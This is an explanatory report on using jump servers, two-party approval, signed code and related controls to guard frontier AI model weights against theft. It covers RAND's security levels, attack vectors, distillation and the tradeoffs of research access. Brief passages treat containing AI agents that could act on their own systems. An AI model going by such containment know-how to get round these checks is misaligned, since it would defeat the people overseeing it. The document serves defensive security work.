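# Jump servers as a model for isolating frontier AI model weights and core systems

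## What a jump server does and what it would protect at an AI company

A jump server, also called a jump host or jump box, is a hardened, closely watched computer that administrators have to pass through to reach machines in a separate, protected part of a network. An administrator who wants to repair a database, for example, logs in to the jump server and connects to the database from there. The database accepts administrative connections only from the jump server. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system management* (2025), part of Australia's government security manual, makes this a formal control, ISM-1387: "Administrative activities are conducted through jump servers."

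Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, could use a jump server to protect their model weights and core systems. The weights are the numbers that make up a model. They are the company's most valuable possession, and anyone who copies them more or less has the model. The core systems include the training clusters, the storage for saved copies of the weights, the servers that answer users' requests, and the signing keys and deployment tools that control all of these. How much a jump server can protect depends on how it works and who its designers expected to log in.

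### Where the design came from

The jump server descends from the bastion host of early internet firewalls. Marcus Ranum, in *Thinking About Firewalls*, defined a bastion host as "a system identified by the firewall administrator as a critical ..." in a network's security. The name comes from the fortified corners of castles, and Ranum expected such a machine to get extra attention, regular audits and perhaps modified software. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the paper as a conference talk from April 1993 in the bibliography of its introduction to firewalls, *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* (1994). The date often given, 1990, can't be right because the paper cites articles from 1992.

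By then, Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker with more than 30,000 machines on its internal network, had been running a working example for years. *A Network Firewall* (Ranum, 1992) describes how one machine, Gatekeeper, was the only one that both the internet and the internal network could reach. A second machine, Gate, stood between Gatekeeper and the internal network and dropped outside traffic from any other source. To reconfigure Gate, an intruder had to break into Gatekeeper, then into one of a short list of trusted internal machines, and from there into Gate. The design was mainly meant to save labour, since a few people could keep one machine in very good order but nobody could vouch for all 30,000. Digital's gateways ran for over six years with "no (discovered) break-in".

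True jump servers appeared later in the 1990s, when companies began renting rack space in shared data centres (co-location). This put their servers and administrators in separate security zones, so the administrators reached the servers through a machine connected to both. At first they paired this machine with a SOCKS proxy, a relay that opens connections on a client's behalf. Later they used SSH, an encrypted remote-login protocol that can carry other connections inside its own, and this became the usual setup.

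A jump server descends from gateways like Digital's, but it exists so that people can log in to it. Ranum wanted to keep ordinary users off the gateway because they pick guessable passwords and leave credentials in files. Digital therefore gave them small relay programs, one per service, instead of logins. Much of the modern guidance on jump servers is meant to recover the safety that Digital gained by keeping users off.

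### One session, step by step

The Australian Signals Directorate, in separate guidance on secure administration, describes the arrangement in enough detail to follow a single session.

Suppose an administrator has to change a setting on a protected server. She starts at a workstation that she uses only for such work. It has no email or internet access, and its firewall allows outgoing remote-login traffic only to the jump server. The jump server first requires a certificate that the organisation issued to that workstation. She then enters a password and a second factor, such as a code from a hardware token. The guidance recommends multi-factor authentication at the workstation, the jump server and the target server.

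She logs in to the jump server with an account that has few privileges. Only then does she switch to a privileged account, with a command such as sudo, and open the onward connection. Splitting the accounts guards against a common attack called pass-the-hash, in which an intruder on a compromised machine harvests the login credentials that earlier sessions left there and replays them elsewhere. The split keeps the privileged credentials off the machines an intruder is most likely to have compromised already.

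Traffic between zones is blocked by default, and the target server accepts administrative traffic only from the jump server. An ordinary office computer cannot administer the target or contact the jump server at all. Even the administrator's hardened workstation cannot contact the target directly. Without that last rule, using the jump server would be optional, and some administrators would skip it when they were busy.

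Meanwhile the jump server records logins, logouts, failed attempts, the programs she runs and the connections she opens. It sends those records to a central, backed-up store. The organisation keeps all its clocks synchronised so that investigators can put events from different machines in order.

Most of the protection comes from three properties: the jump server is the only path, it runs little software, and it keeps a record.

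Being the only path makes misbehaviour easy to spot. If every legitimate administrative connection starts at one address, a remote-desktop attempt from anywhere else is suspicious before anyone looks at its contents. It also concentrates the danger. Ranum judged gateways by their "zone of risk", the set of machines an outsider can attack directly. A gateway shrinks that zone to roughly one machine, and if the machine falls, the zone can grow back to the whole network. To the complaint that this puts all the eggs in one basket, Ranum answered that it is at least a trustworthy basket. The Australian Signals Directorate is less cheerful: minor configuration mistakes can turn a jump server into a liability, because it reaches so many systems and attackers will go looking for it. (Advocates of "zero trust", who would have every system check every request wherever it comes from, press the same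 point harder.)

*Firewalls*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, argues that most software is buggy, so most security software has security bugs, and a machine that runs much less code should have fewer of them. This is a good reason to limit a jump server to the ports and services it needs, though it doesn't guarantee that a particular machine will have fewer security bugs.

The worst outcome Ranum could imagine was an attacker taking over a gateway completely and leaving no trace of how. Digital's gateways wrote their logs to two machines on the internal network as well as to their own disks, so an intruder who took over a gateway did not automatically control every copy of the logs.

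The jump server is the only administrative path to the protected servers, but other traffic can bypass it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance allows ordinary users' machines to send business traffic, such as web and mail, straight to those servers, and the jump server does nothing to protect that route. This is a large exception for AI companies, because their business traffic consists of customers' prompts and the model's answers, and the machines that receive the prompts hold the weights.

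### What the designers assumed about the user

US power-grid rules state more of these assumptions explicitly than most documents do. *CIP Definitions* (2024), from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, gives the approved definition of "interactive remote access". An "intermediate system", the grid's term for something very like a jump server, exists to restrict this kind of access. Access counts only if a person initiates it from outside the protected perimeter. The definition expressly excludes system-to-system communication, meaning communication between programs. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved revised definitions in its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The 2024 final draft of the revision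 kept both the phrase "by a person" and the exclusion of communication between programs.

Taken with the Australian guidance, the picture of the user comes to this:

- The user is a person, who types at human speed, can do one or two things at once, and has a job to lose.
- The user starts outside the zone. The checks all happen on the way in.
- There are few users. Somebody has to issue each of them a workstation, a certificate and a token, and somebody has to read the logs they generate.
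- Each user is identifiable. The Australian Signals Directorate wants every privileged account linked to one individual, so that a line in the log leads to a name.
- The user is distinct from the thing behind the gateway.

The last item in the list is rarely written down, presumably because conventional protected systems, such as databases, don't try to log in and administer themselves. The closest written rule is control ISM-1899 in the Australian Signals Directorate's manual, which stops network devices outside the administrative infrastructure from opening connections into it. Under this rule, a protected server may respond to a connection from the jump server but may not initiate one. An AI model working as an agent, using tools such as a command line, makes every item in the list harder to rely on, especially this one.

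### Firewalls, guards, one-way links and air gaps

Several other arrangements stand between networks, and people use the names loosely.

A firewall filters traffic by rule, mostly according to its source, its destination and the service it appears to use. A jump server depends on firewalls because their rules make it the only path to the systems behind it. But a firewall that allows a service will often also allow other traffic carried inside it. Ranum demonstrated this by sending full internet sessions through a firewall inside the packets of the Domain Name System, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

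A guard inspects the content of what passes through it. Military engineers began building guards in the late 1970s to control what left classified systems, and one early design sent outgoing email through a human reviewer. A guard might allow only messages that follow a fixed format, go to listed addresses, and carry the right security label. Its builders try to keep the checking software small enough that they can show an outsider it works even under attack, which few people attempt for an ordinary firewall.

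A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that carries data in only one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no software error can send anything back. An organisation can use one to bring updates into a protected zone or to send logs out of it. It can't carry a login session, because that needs traffic both ways.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, so a network that administrators can reach through a jump server is not air-gapped, no matter how strict the jump server is. According to a list of common questions that NIST reprinted in its firewall guide in 1994, a firewall can protect against any kind of network attack "if you unplug it", and a site with really secret data should isolate those systems from the rest of the corporate network. A magnetic tape, according to the same list, exports data just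 as effectively as a network does. Air gaps still commonly fail this way, because people carry things across them.

### What model weights are, and how big

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers that the program multiplies and adds. Training adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. The finished numbers are the weights.

The size of the weights follows from how many there are and how precisely the company stores each one:

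size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter, or 1 TB at one byte. Companies seldom publish parameter counts for their best models, so the trillion is only illustrative, but it gives a size in the right range. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, which much of the later discussion builds on, the US policy research organisation RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially.

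During training, the weights are spread over many chips, because an AI chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a tenth of 2 TB. The cluster also writes a checkpoint to storage at intervals, so that a crash doesn't force training to start over. Checkpoints are larger than the weights because they include running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume. In one common setup, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for the trillion-parameter model. Old checkpoints accumulate, and one from near the end of a run is almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

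Each group of servers that answers requests to a model needs a complete copy of the weights in memory, and a popular model runs on many such groups, often in several data centres. Researchers also want copies to fine-tune. RAND counted five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, the public interface for customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. It treated gathering the copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for most other controls, since a thief needs only one forgotten, badly protected copy. A stricter version is the weight enclave, a network zone holding only the systems that must read the weights directly.

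RAND argued for guarding the weights in particular, partly because they are valuable and partly because protecting them is feasible. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief with the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model. The model's design is also secret, but it is harder to protect because many engineers need to know it and can memorise it. Nobody can memorise 2 TB of weights, and most people who use a model at work never need to read the file. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

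The large size of model weights helps defenders, because a limit on outgoing data makes large files slow to steal. In 1992, Digital had a remote-login gateway that capped outgoing data at 1200 baud, which would noticeably slow anyone copying files out without affecting someone typing commands. Ranum reported that the gateway was still under review before general use. At 1200 baud, or roughly 150 bytes a second, copying out 2 TB would take more than 400 years.

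No company could serve a popular model through a link that slow. RAND listed size and constant online availability as its two basic technical assumptions about frontier models. The need for constant availability rules out the simplest answer, an air gap, for the copies that are answering customers, though a company can still put one around a stored copy.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security mostly use a scale from the same report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways attackers could get at a company's weights, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Each level has a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures the experts thought such a system would need and includes all the measures from the levels below.

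| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A measure for the weights at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers attacking at random | Weights stay inside the company, with best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights sit only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Users reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
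| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

The definitions are worded more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at that time, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority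 state operation. Some also insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, a cut that others called unnecessary or unworkable.

An ordinary jump server falls around the middle of this scale. It controls who reaches a machine and leaves a record for investigators. SL3 requires more, because an insider with a valid login passes through the jump server legitimately. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes a restricted software interface that limits what that person can do with the weights after logging in. At SL4, RAND does not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at security-critical points, and a standard jump server is a general-purpose computer running software. A company aiming for SL4 could keep its jump servers, but it would also need specialised hardware at the boundary and enough independent layers of security that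 three would remain if one failed.

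## Deciding what goes behind the gateway

Before a company can build any of these layers, it needs a list of the assets to protect and a list of the traffic each one depends on. The traffic usually causes more trouble, because every kind the company allows is an opening in the boundary.

### The assets

The weights go behind the gateway first, followed by every other copy of them. RAND lists the copies that companies tend to lose track of: backups, local copies that research teams made for their own use, checkpoints left over from training, and copies that researchers meant to delete but didn't. Uber, for example, kept backups of user data in a test environment with weaker security, where attackers accessed them. The backup system also belongs behind the gateway, because it has to read everything it backs up.

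Some assets contain no weights but control the machines that do. A cluster scheduler decides which program runs on which chips, so anyone who controls it can start a program on the machines that hold the weights. RAND reports that hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, open to the internet without a password. Attackers also exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use to run their workloads. They compromised models and stole computing time to mine cryptocurrency.

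A stolen signing key is dangerous for a similar reason. A company uses the key to add a cryptographic signature to its software, and a well-configured machine runs only software with a valid signature. A thief with the key can pass off a malicious program as the company's own without logging in.

Training code is the hardest asset to place. It has to run next to the weights, but many engineers need to read and change it, and bringing them all inside the boundary would defeat its purpose. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), a first draft of a standard for RAND's top security level, separates the place where people write code from the place where it runs. Its weight enclave holds the systems for training, fine-tuning, answering requests, and studying a model's internal workings. Code must be tested and signed before it enters. Experiments that AI models run themselves stay outside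 the enclave, in confined environments on a wider protected network. This keeps the enclave small but makes the signing keys even more valuable, because a signature now lets a program run beside the weights.

The inventory should also include emergency accounts. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers of access control, a few people in operations or legal departments may have "break glass" access to everything, including all the encryption keys. Some of those people know little about computer security.

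### The traffic

At least seven kinds of traffic have to cross the boundary. The volumes here are rough figures for a large developer.

| Traffic | Direction | Volume | Who or what starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | In, with screen output coming back | Kilobytes per second | A person |
| Code deployment | In | Megabytes to gigabytes per release | A program, often after a person approves the change |
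| Training data | In | Tens of terabytes or more | A program |
| Customer queries and answers | Both ways | Kilobytes each, many millions a day | A customer or a customer's program |
| Experiment results | Out | A few bytes for a score, gigabytes for detailed logs | Usually a program |
| Software packages | In, after a request goes out | Megabytes to gigabytes each | Usually a program |
| Weights going to other data centres or backups | Out, to another protected zone | Terabytes | Usually a program |

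Jump servers were built only for the traffic in the first row. A company could still send some of the other traffic through one inside an SSH session. Capacity wouldn't necessarily be a problem, since 10 TB of training data would take about 22 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

A jump server mainly checks who is connecting. For software packages and training datasets, the contents matter more, and a jump server doesn't check them. It also doesn't check whether a file labeled as an experiment result is really a piece of the model. Automated traffic weakens the checks that a jump server does make. A program that deploys code can't press the button on a hardware token, so somebody has to store its credentials on a machine, where an intruder may find them.

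Each kind of traffic therefore needs its own gateway with its own check. Code needs a signature check, packages can come through an internal proxy, and training data can arrive over a one-way link. The last row of the table, weights leaving the zone, is easy to forget. The company has a legitimate reason to send weights out whenever it starts serving a model from another data centre, so any rule against large outgoing transfers needs an exception, and a thief will try to disguise the theft as one of these permitted transfers.

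### Which attacks a gateway stops

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, which give some idea of how much any gateway can do. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, or if enough of its experts vouched for it. It sorted the vectors into nine groups but did not rate gateways against them, so the ratings below are inferred from how a gateway works.

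| Group of attacks | Vectors | Effect of a well-run gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Blocks other ways in, but only to copies and machines in the inventory |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Blocks most direct attacks from outside and hinders the rest |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Hinders |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Hinders a little, since the gateway is one of those controls |
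| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Hinders three, doesn't touch model extraction or distillation |
| Eavesdropping, signal leaks and crossing air gaps | 3 | Barely touches |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Barely touches |
| Bribery, extortion and other work on people | 5 | Barely touches |
| Physical access | 7 | Doesn't touch |

A gateway works best against attackers who search the internet for easy targets. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware reportedly made $5.9 million by 2018, partly by exploiting flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. Leaving a server behind a gateway unpatched is still a bad idea, but strangers can't connect to it directly.

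Stolen credentials are harder to stop. An intruder who has only a password can't get through a jump server that also requires a certificate and a hardware token. But an intruder who controls the administrator's computer may not need to steal any of these, and can wait for the administrator to log in. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, the attackers broke into an employee's home computer through a flaw in media software for which a fix had been available for more than two years. They recorded the employee's password as it was typed and used it to reach sensitive company data.

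The most capable attackers may target the gateway itself. RAND distinguishes an attacker with two zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) from a state with 50. A jump server runs little software, so an attacker with two may find that neither works on it, but a state with 50 has a much better chance. Someone can also plant a flaw in the software before it's installed. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in open-source code that some Linux systems loaded as part of SSH, the protocol most jump servers rely on.

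The remaining 20 of the 38 vectors are the bottom four groups in the table, plus extraction and distillation. A thief who carries a server out of the building doesn't use the network. A compromised chip or software library arrives as an ordinary delivery. A bribed administrator already has a valid login. Counting vectors is a crude measure, because RAND's list gives password guessing and a military takeover of the data centre one entry each. But RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and strong defences against one group of attacks don't make up for weak ones against another.

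Other measures have to cover what a gateway can't. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, which makes a stolen disk unreadable without the key. Encryption alone isn't enough, as RAND pointed out in 2024, because an intruder with physical access can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs about $180.

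For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. The top priority was a national policy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no company can supply for itself. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a machine is processing it, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. The paper also calls for personnel vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but this conflict of interest has little bearing on the hardware and vetting items.

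### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies what a model can do without access to its weights. A developer sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The technique is legitimate and common in AI research, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A rival that distills a competitor's model against its terms of use gets some of the benefit of the competitor's research without paying the full cost.

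*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. (A token is about three-quarters of a word.) OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations against Chinese firms, including three of these six, earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

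According to the agencies, the companies mostly tried to look like ordinary customers. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent requests through cloud providers and resellers, some of which automatically obscured the user's identity. They also used grey-market proxies called "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' geographic restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

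The original R1 could not have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the agencies list among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, because they came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release. Later versions of DeepSeek's models could have learned from them. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, which is a much stronger claim than saying it happened on a large scale.

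Even so, a gateway is poorly suited to stopping this, because the company has agreed to send every one of these answers. At about four bytes of text per token, a billion tokens is also only 4 GB, or one five-hundredth of a 2 TB set of weights, so a limit designed to catch the theft of weights wouldn't catch this. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a cap on the number of queries from one set of credentials, but a rival can spread its queries over many accounts and several providers.

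The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that goes straight to its maximum usage, and sharing that information between companies. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Honest customers whom the company suspected by mistake would also get worse answers, and might never find out why. The agencies say distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

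A rival that distills a model has to pay for its own training run and ends up with an imitation. In a related attack, model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have used this method to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the matrices that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

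### Secrets that people carry in their heads

A company can also lose control of the knowledge of how to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the report on weights, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model more cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

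Unlike the weights, an insight may fit in a few sentences. Some of the 20 experts whom RAND consulted said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent such leaks. The same insight may exist as code, in an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and a thief needs only one of these.

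Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have made all of its later models much more useful.

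Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for insights. Most come from the earlier list, but six are specific to insights, including reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and risks from former employees. The experts worried most about attacks on people. They also thought even amateurs could manage several of the attacks, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords, than on the attacker's skill.

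The main defence is compartmentalisation, or splitting up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The report sets out five levels to match those for weights. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At level 5, staff can work in no more than one of the most sensitive compartments, cannot work remotely on protected insights, and may have to live on site.

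Researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, so strict compartments slow down the work that produces insights. The experts mostly accepted that strong protection is needed and that it slows research, but they disagreed about when the protection justifies the delay. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

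A gateway can protect part of this knowledge. It can control who opens the code repository and the internal documents, and guarding the weights also protects any techniques a thief could work out from them. It can't control what people say after they read the documents. An internal AI tool, such as a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase, may also reveal a compartment's secrets to an employee who has no permission to see them.

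## Building the access path for people

Engineers have to get behind the gateway to replace failed machines, update the serving software and find out why a training run has stalled, and a few researchers have to work on the weights themselves. RAND's SL3 benchmark suggests that few people need access to the weights. It allows up to 100 people to run their own code against the weights with a cap on what they take out, 50 to work on the weights directly in an isolated network, and 20 to make copies, which is at most 170 people in total. A company can afford to spend a lot of money on each of them, so the main drawback of a strict access path is the delay and annoyance it causes them.

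### Workstations and logins

The path starts at a workstation that the administrator uses only for administrative work. *Jump Servers* (Kowalke, 2018), a technical brief for Virginia's state IT agency, recommends using such a workstation together with a jump server and blocking all incoming connections to the workstation. Some organisations let these workstations reach a few approved websites, usually fewer than ten and mostly for software downloads.

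A cheaper arrangement puts two virtual machines, or one virtual and one real, on the same hardware. If only one is virtual, it is safer to use that one for email and the real one for administration. Malware that arrives by email then has to break out of the virtual machine before it can do much harm. If the roles are reversed, the malware already controls the computer around the administrative machine and can record every password the administrator types.

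Companies can also limit who gets a dedicated workstation. The *Privileged users security policy* of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions divides privileged staff into four tiers and requires dedicated workstations only for the top two. Staff who reset passwords are in the lowest tier. An AI company should be careful about copying that placement, because someone who can reset the login of a person with access to the weights can log in as that person.

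The main drawback of a dedicated workstation is inconvenience. An administrator who gets a puzzling error message can't paste it into a search engine, and may be tempted to copy it to another computer with a USB stick.

RAND accepts login codes from a text message or an app at SL1 but asks for hardware security keys from SL2 upwards. A code works for anyone who has it, so a fake login page can collect one and pass it to the real site. A security key signs a challenge tied to the address of the site that asked for it, and the real site rejects a signature meant for the fake one.

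A security key doesn't stop an intruder who already controls the workstation. RAND therefore proposes requiring the key again for every sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about 60 seconds after the last check. Someone who works steadily for eight hours could have to touch the key 480 times. After a week, most people would touch it whenever it blinked, even when an intruder had triggered the request. It might work better to ask less often and show on a separate screen what the touch will approve.

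People also lose their keys. If a company issues replacements over the phone, an attacker can call the help desk and pose as an employee who lost one. The company can avoid this by registering a spare key for each person in advance and locking it in a safe.

### Permission for one task

Under the SL3 benchmark, nobody has persistent access to the weights. An administrator asks for access to a particular machine, for a stated reason and a limited time. If the request is approved, a service issues a certificate that the machine accepts for, say, two hours.

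The older method is to give each administrator permanent SSH keys. In a 2022 guest post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a software industry group, Michael Shieh points out that 50 administrators with a separate key pair for each of 200 servers need 10,000 pairs. Replacing them every three months, as he recommends, means 40,000 replacements a year. Many people would use one key everywhere instead, and then a single theft opens every server. Shared accounts are worse. Kowalke cites NIST guidance that a company should change the keys on a shared account whenever anyone loses access to it, since that person may have kept a copy. A two-hour certificate expires without anyone having to cancel it.

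The service that issues the certificates is a very attractive target, because whoever controls it can grant themselves access to anything. It belongs behind the gateway with the signing keys. Training runs are also difficult, because they can last for months. Each has to run under its own account, which amounts to permanent access unless the company restricts the account to that one job.

Approval also takes time. RAND wants security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen, and accepts that this may cause a significant delay.

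### A second person

Two-party authorization requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. RAND's SL3 benchmark applies it to changes in sensitive code. Making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security. In Thiergart's draft standard for SL5, at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must come from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff grades. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so neither can use it alone.

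A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose 50 people have access, and an attacker has a 1% chance of bribing any one of them or taking over their computer. The chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The chance of compromising at least two people is about 9%. With only 20 people, the chance of compromising at least one falls to 18%, and the chance of compromising at least two falls to a little under 2%. The two-party rule therefore works much better when the group is small. The calculation assumes that each person is compromised independently, which understates the risk, since an attacker inside one employee's computer is well placed to reach a colleague's.

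RAND's SL4 benchmark requires changes to the code that controls access to the weights to wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has compromised several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. Urgent repairs have to wait too. A company can keep a faster route for emergencies, but attackers will try to use it. RAND warns specifically about "force submit" features that let one person skip the review. Approvers can also become careless if nearly every request they see is legitimate.

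### Recordings and side doors

Session recording lets an investigator replay what an administrator typed and saw, which is much more than ordinary logs contain. The recording has to be out of reach of anyone who takes over the gateway. At SL2, RAND asks for a store that accepts new records but doesn't allow edits. At SL4, the protection is in hardware, such as a one-way link to a separate network. An intruder on the gateway could still stop sending records, so an alarm should go off if they suddenly stop arriving.

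A gateway can carry an SSH session in two ways, and the choice affects where the session can be recorded. The gateway can decrypt the administrator's connection and open a second one to the target. It can then read and record the whole session, but an intruder on the gateway can read it too. Or the gateway can relay a single encrypted connection that it cannot read, so the target has to make the recording. Centrify, a security vendor quoted by Kowalke that sold software for controls on the target, favoured that approach because an attacker who finds another way in bypasses any controls at the gateway. But an administrator with full control of the target may be able to switch off a recorder there. A company that worries most about its own staff should record at the gateway, and one that worries most about flaws in the gateway should record at the target.

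Somebody also has to review the recordings. Fifty administrators who each work two hours a day behind the gateway produce 100 hours of recordings daily. RAND suggests that people check a sample while software looks for anomalies in the rest.

The access path protects a target only if the target refuses every other route. Doyensec's *Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies* (2023) quotes Google's description of doing this for one kind of gateway. Each target is configured to accept calls only from the gateway, and its configuration lists which roles may make which calls. But a server usually has other entrances, including the cluster scheduler, the cloud provider's web console and a small maintenance computer on the circuit board that works even when the server is switched off. The company has to close each of these or put it behind a gateway.

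If all access must go through a gateway, a broken gateway will lock out the people who could repair it. Google therefore accepts "audited emergency access" as a way to change production systems, alongside automation and gateways that run approved commands.

### Command line, menu or signed code

The company also has to decide how much people can do once they get through. It has roughly three options.

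The most permissive option is a full command line, which lets the administrator run any command her account allows. It is the best tool for unforeseen problems. The gateway checks her identity and may record what she does, but it doesn't evaluate her commands. As Shieh points out, anyone who can open an SSH session to a server can usually also copy files from it.

Limiting engineers to a fixed menu of commands is stricter. At Google, gateways called safe proxies review, approve and run risky commands on an engineer's behalf. The engineer sends a request, the proxy checks whether her role permits it, and a program on the target carries it out. Google wanted to prevent accidents as well as attacks. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster with no users but shuts it down in a busy one, because of a typo or a command typed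 in the wrong window. A proxy can check whether the cluster is busy and, if it is, refuse the command.

Somebody has to write and maintain every command on the menu, and a carelessly written one can give users access to the full command line again. For example, a command that opens a log file in a text editor may let the user start a command line from inside the editor.

The strictest option is to allow only signed code and no interactive sessions. Thiergart's draft admits only tested and signed code to weight enclaves and bans interactive coding inside them, so people must submit finished programs from outside. The AI chips check the signatures themselves, down to the small routines that make up a job. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference (running a model inside protected hardware) includes a related guarantee called attestation. The hardware produces cryptographic proof of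 which program is running, so staff can check it without logging in.

The differences are easiest to see in a single job. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. This is interpretability research, the study of how a model works inside. She plans to run 10,000 statements through the model, record its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) at one layer, and train a small classifier on them. With 200 tokens per statement, and 10,000 activations of two bytes each per token, the recordings come to

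10,000 × 200 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 40 GB

The finished classifier needs one number per activation, or about 20 kilobytes.

An interpretability researcher with a full command line can load the model, find that one layer shows nothing, and try another, perhaps ten times in a morning. But her software can read every weight, so she or an intruder in her session could save the whole model. RAND says that popular interpretability software fails its SL3 requirements for this reason.

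The SL3 benchmark still allows a command line in two settings. One is an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or take out electronic devices. The other is a server where the researcher can run any code she likes but export very little data. RAND's example is a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher. At that rate, she could export the classifier at once but would need more than three years to export the 40 GB of recordings, so she would have to do her analysis on the server.

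With a menu, she picks a command that takes a list of statements and a layer number, trains the classifier inside, and returns it. This works well if many researchers want the same thing. If she then wants to alter the activations halfway through and see how the answer changes, she may have to wait for someone to write a new command.

The author of that command has to think hard about what it returns. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W. Suppose a command lets her choose x and returns the result:

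y = Wx

If she sends x = (1, 0, 0, …), the answer is the first column of W. After 10,000 such requests, one for each column, she has all 100 million weights in the 10,000-by-10,000 matrix. RAND gives a simpler example, a function that reads one weight by its position. Anyone can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model, even though the function looks harmless.

With signed code, a researcher writes her program outside the enclave, tests it on a smaller model that needs less protection, and submits it for review. If it crashes on the large model, she gets an error log and submits it again. RAND's 24-hour wait applies to changes in the code that guards the weights. If the company also applied it to research jobs, ten attempts that would otherwise fit in a morning would take her ten days.

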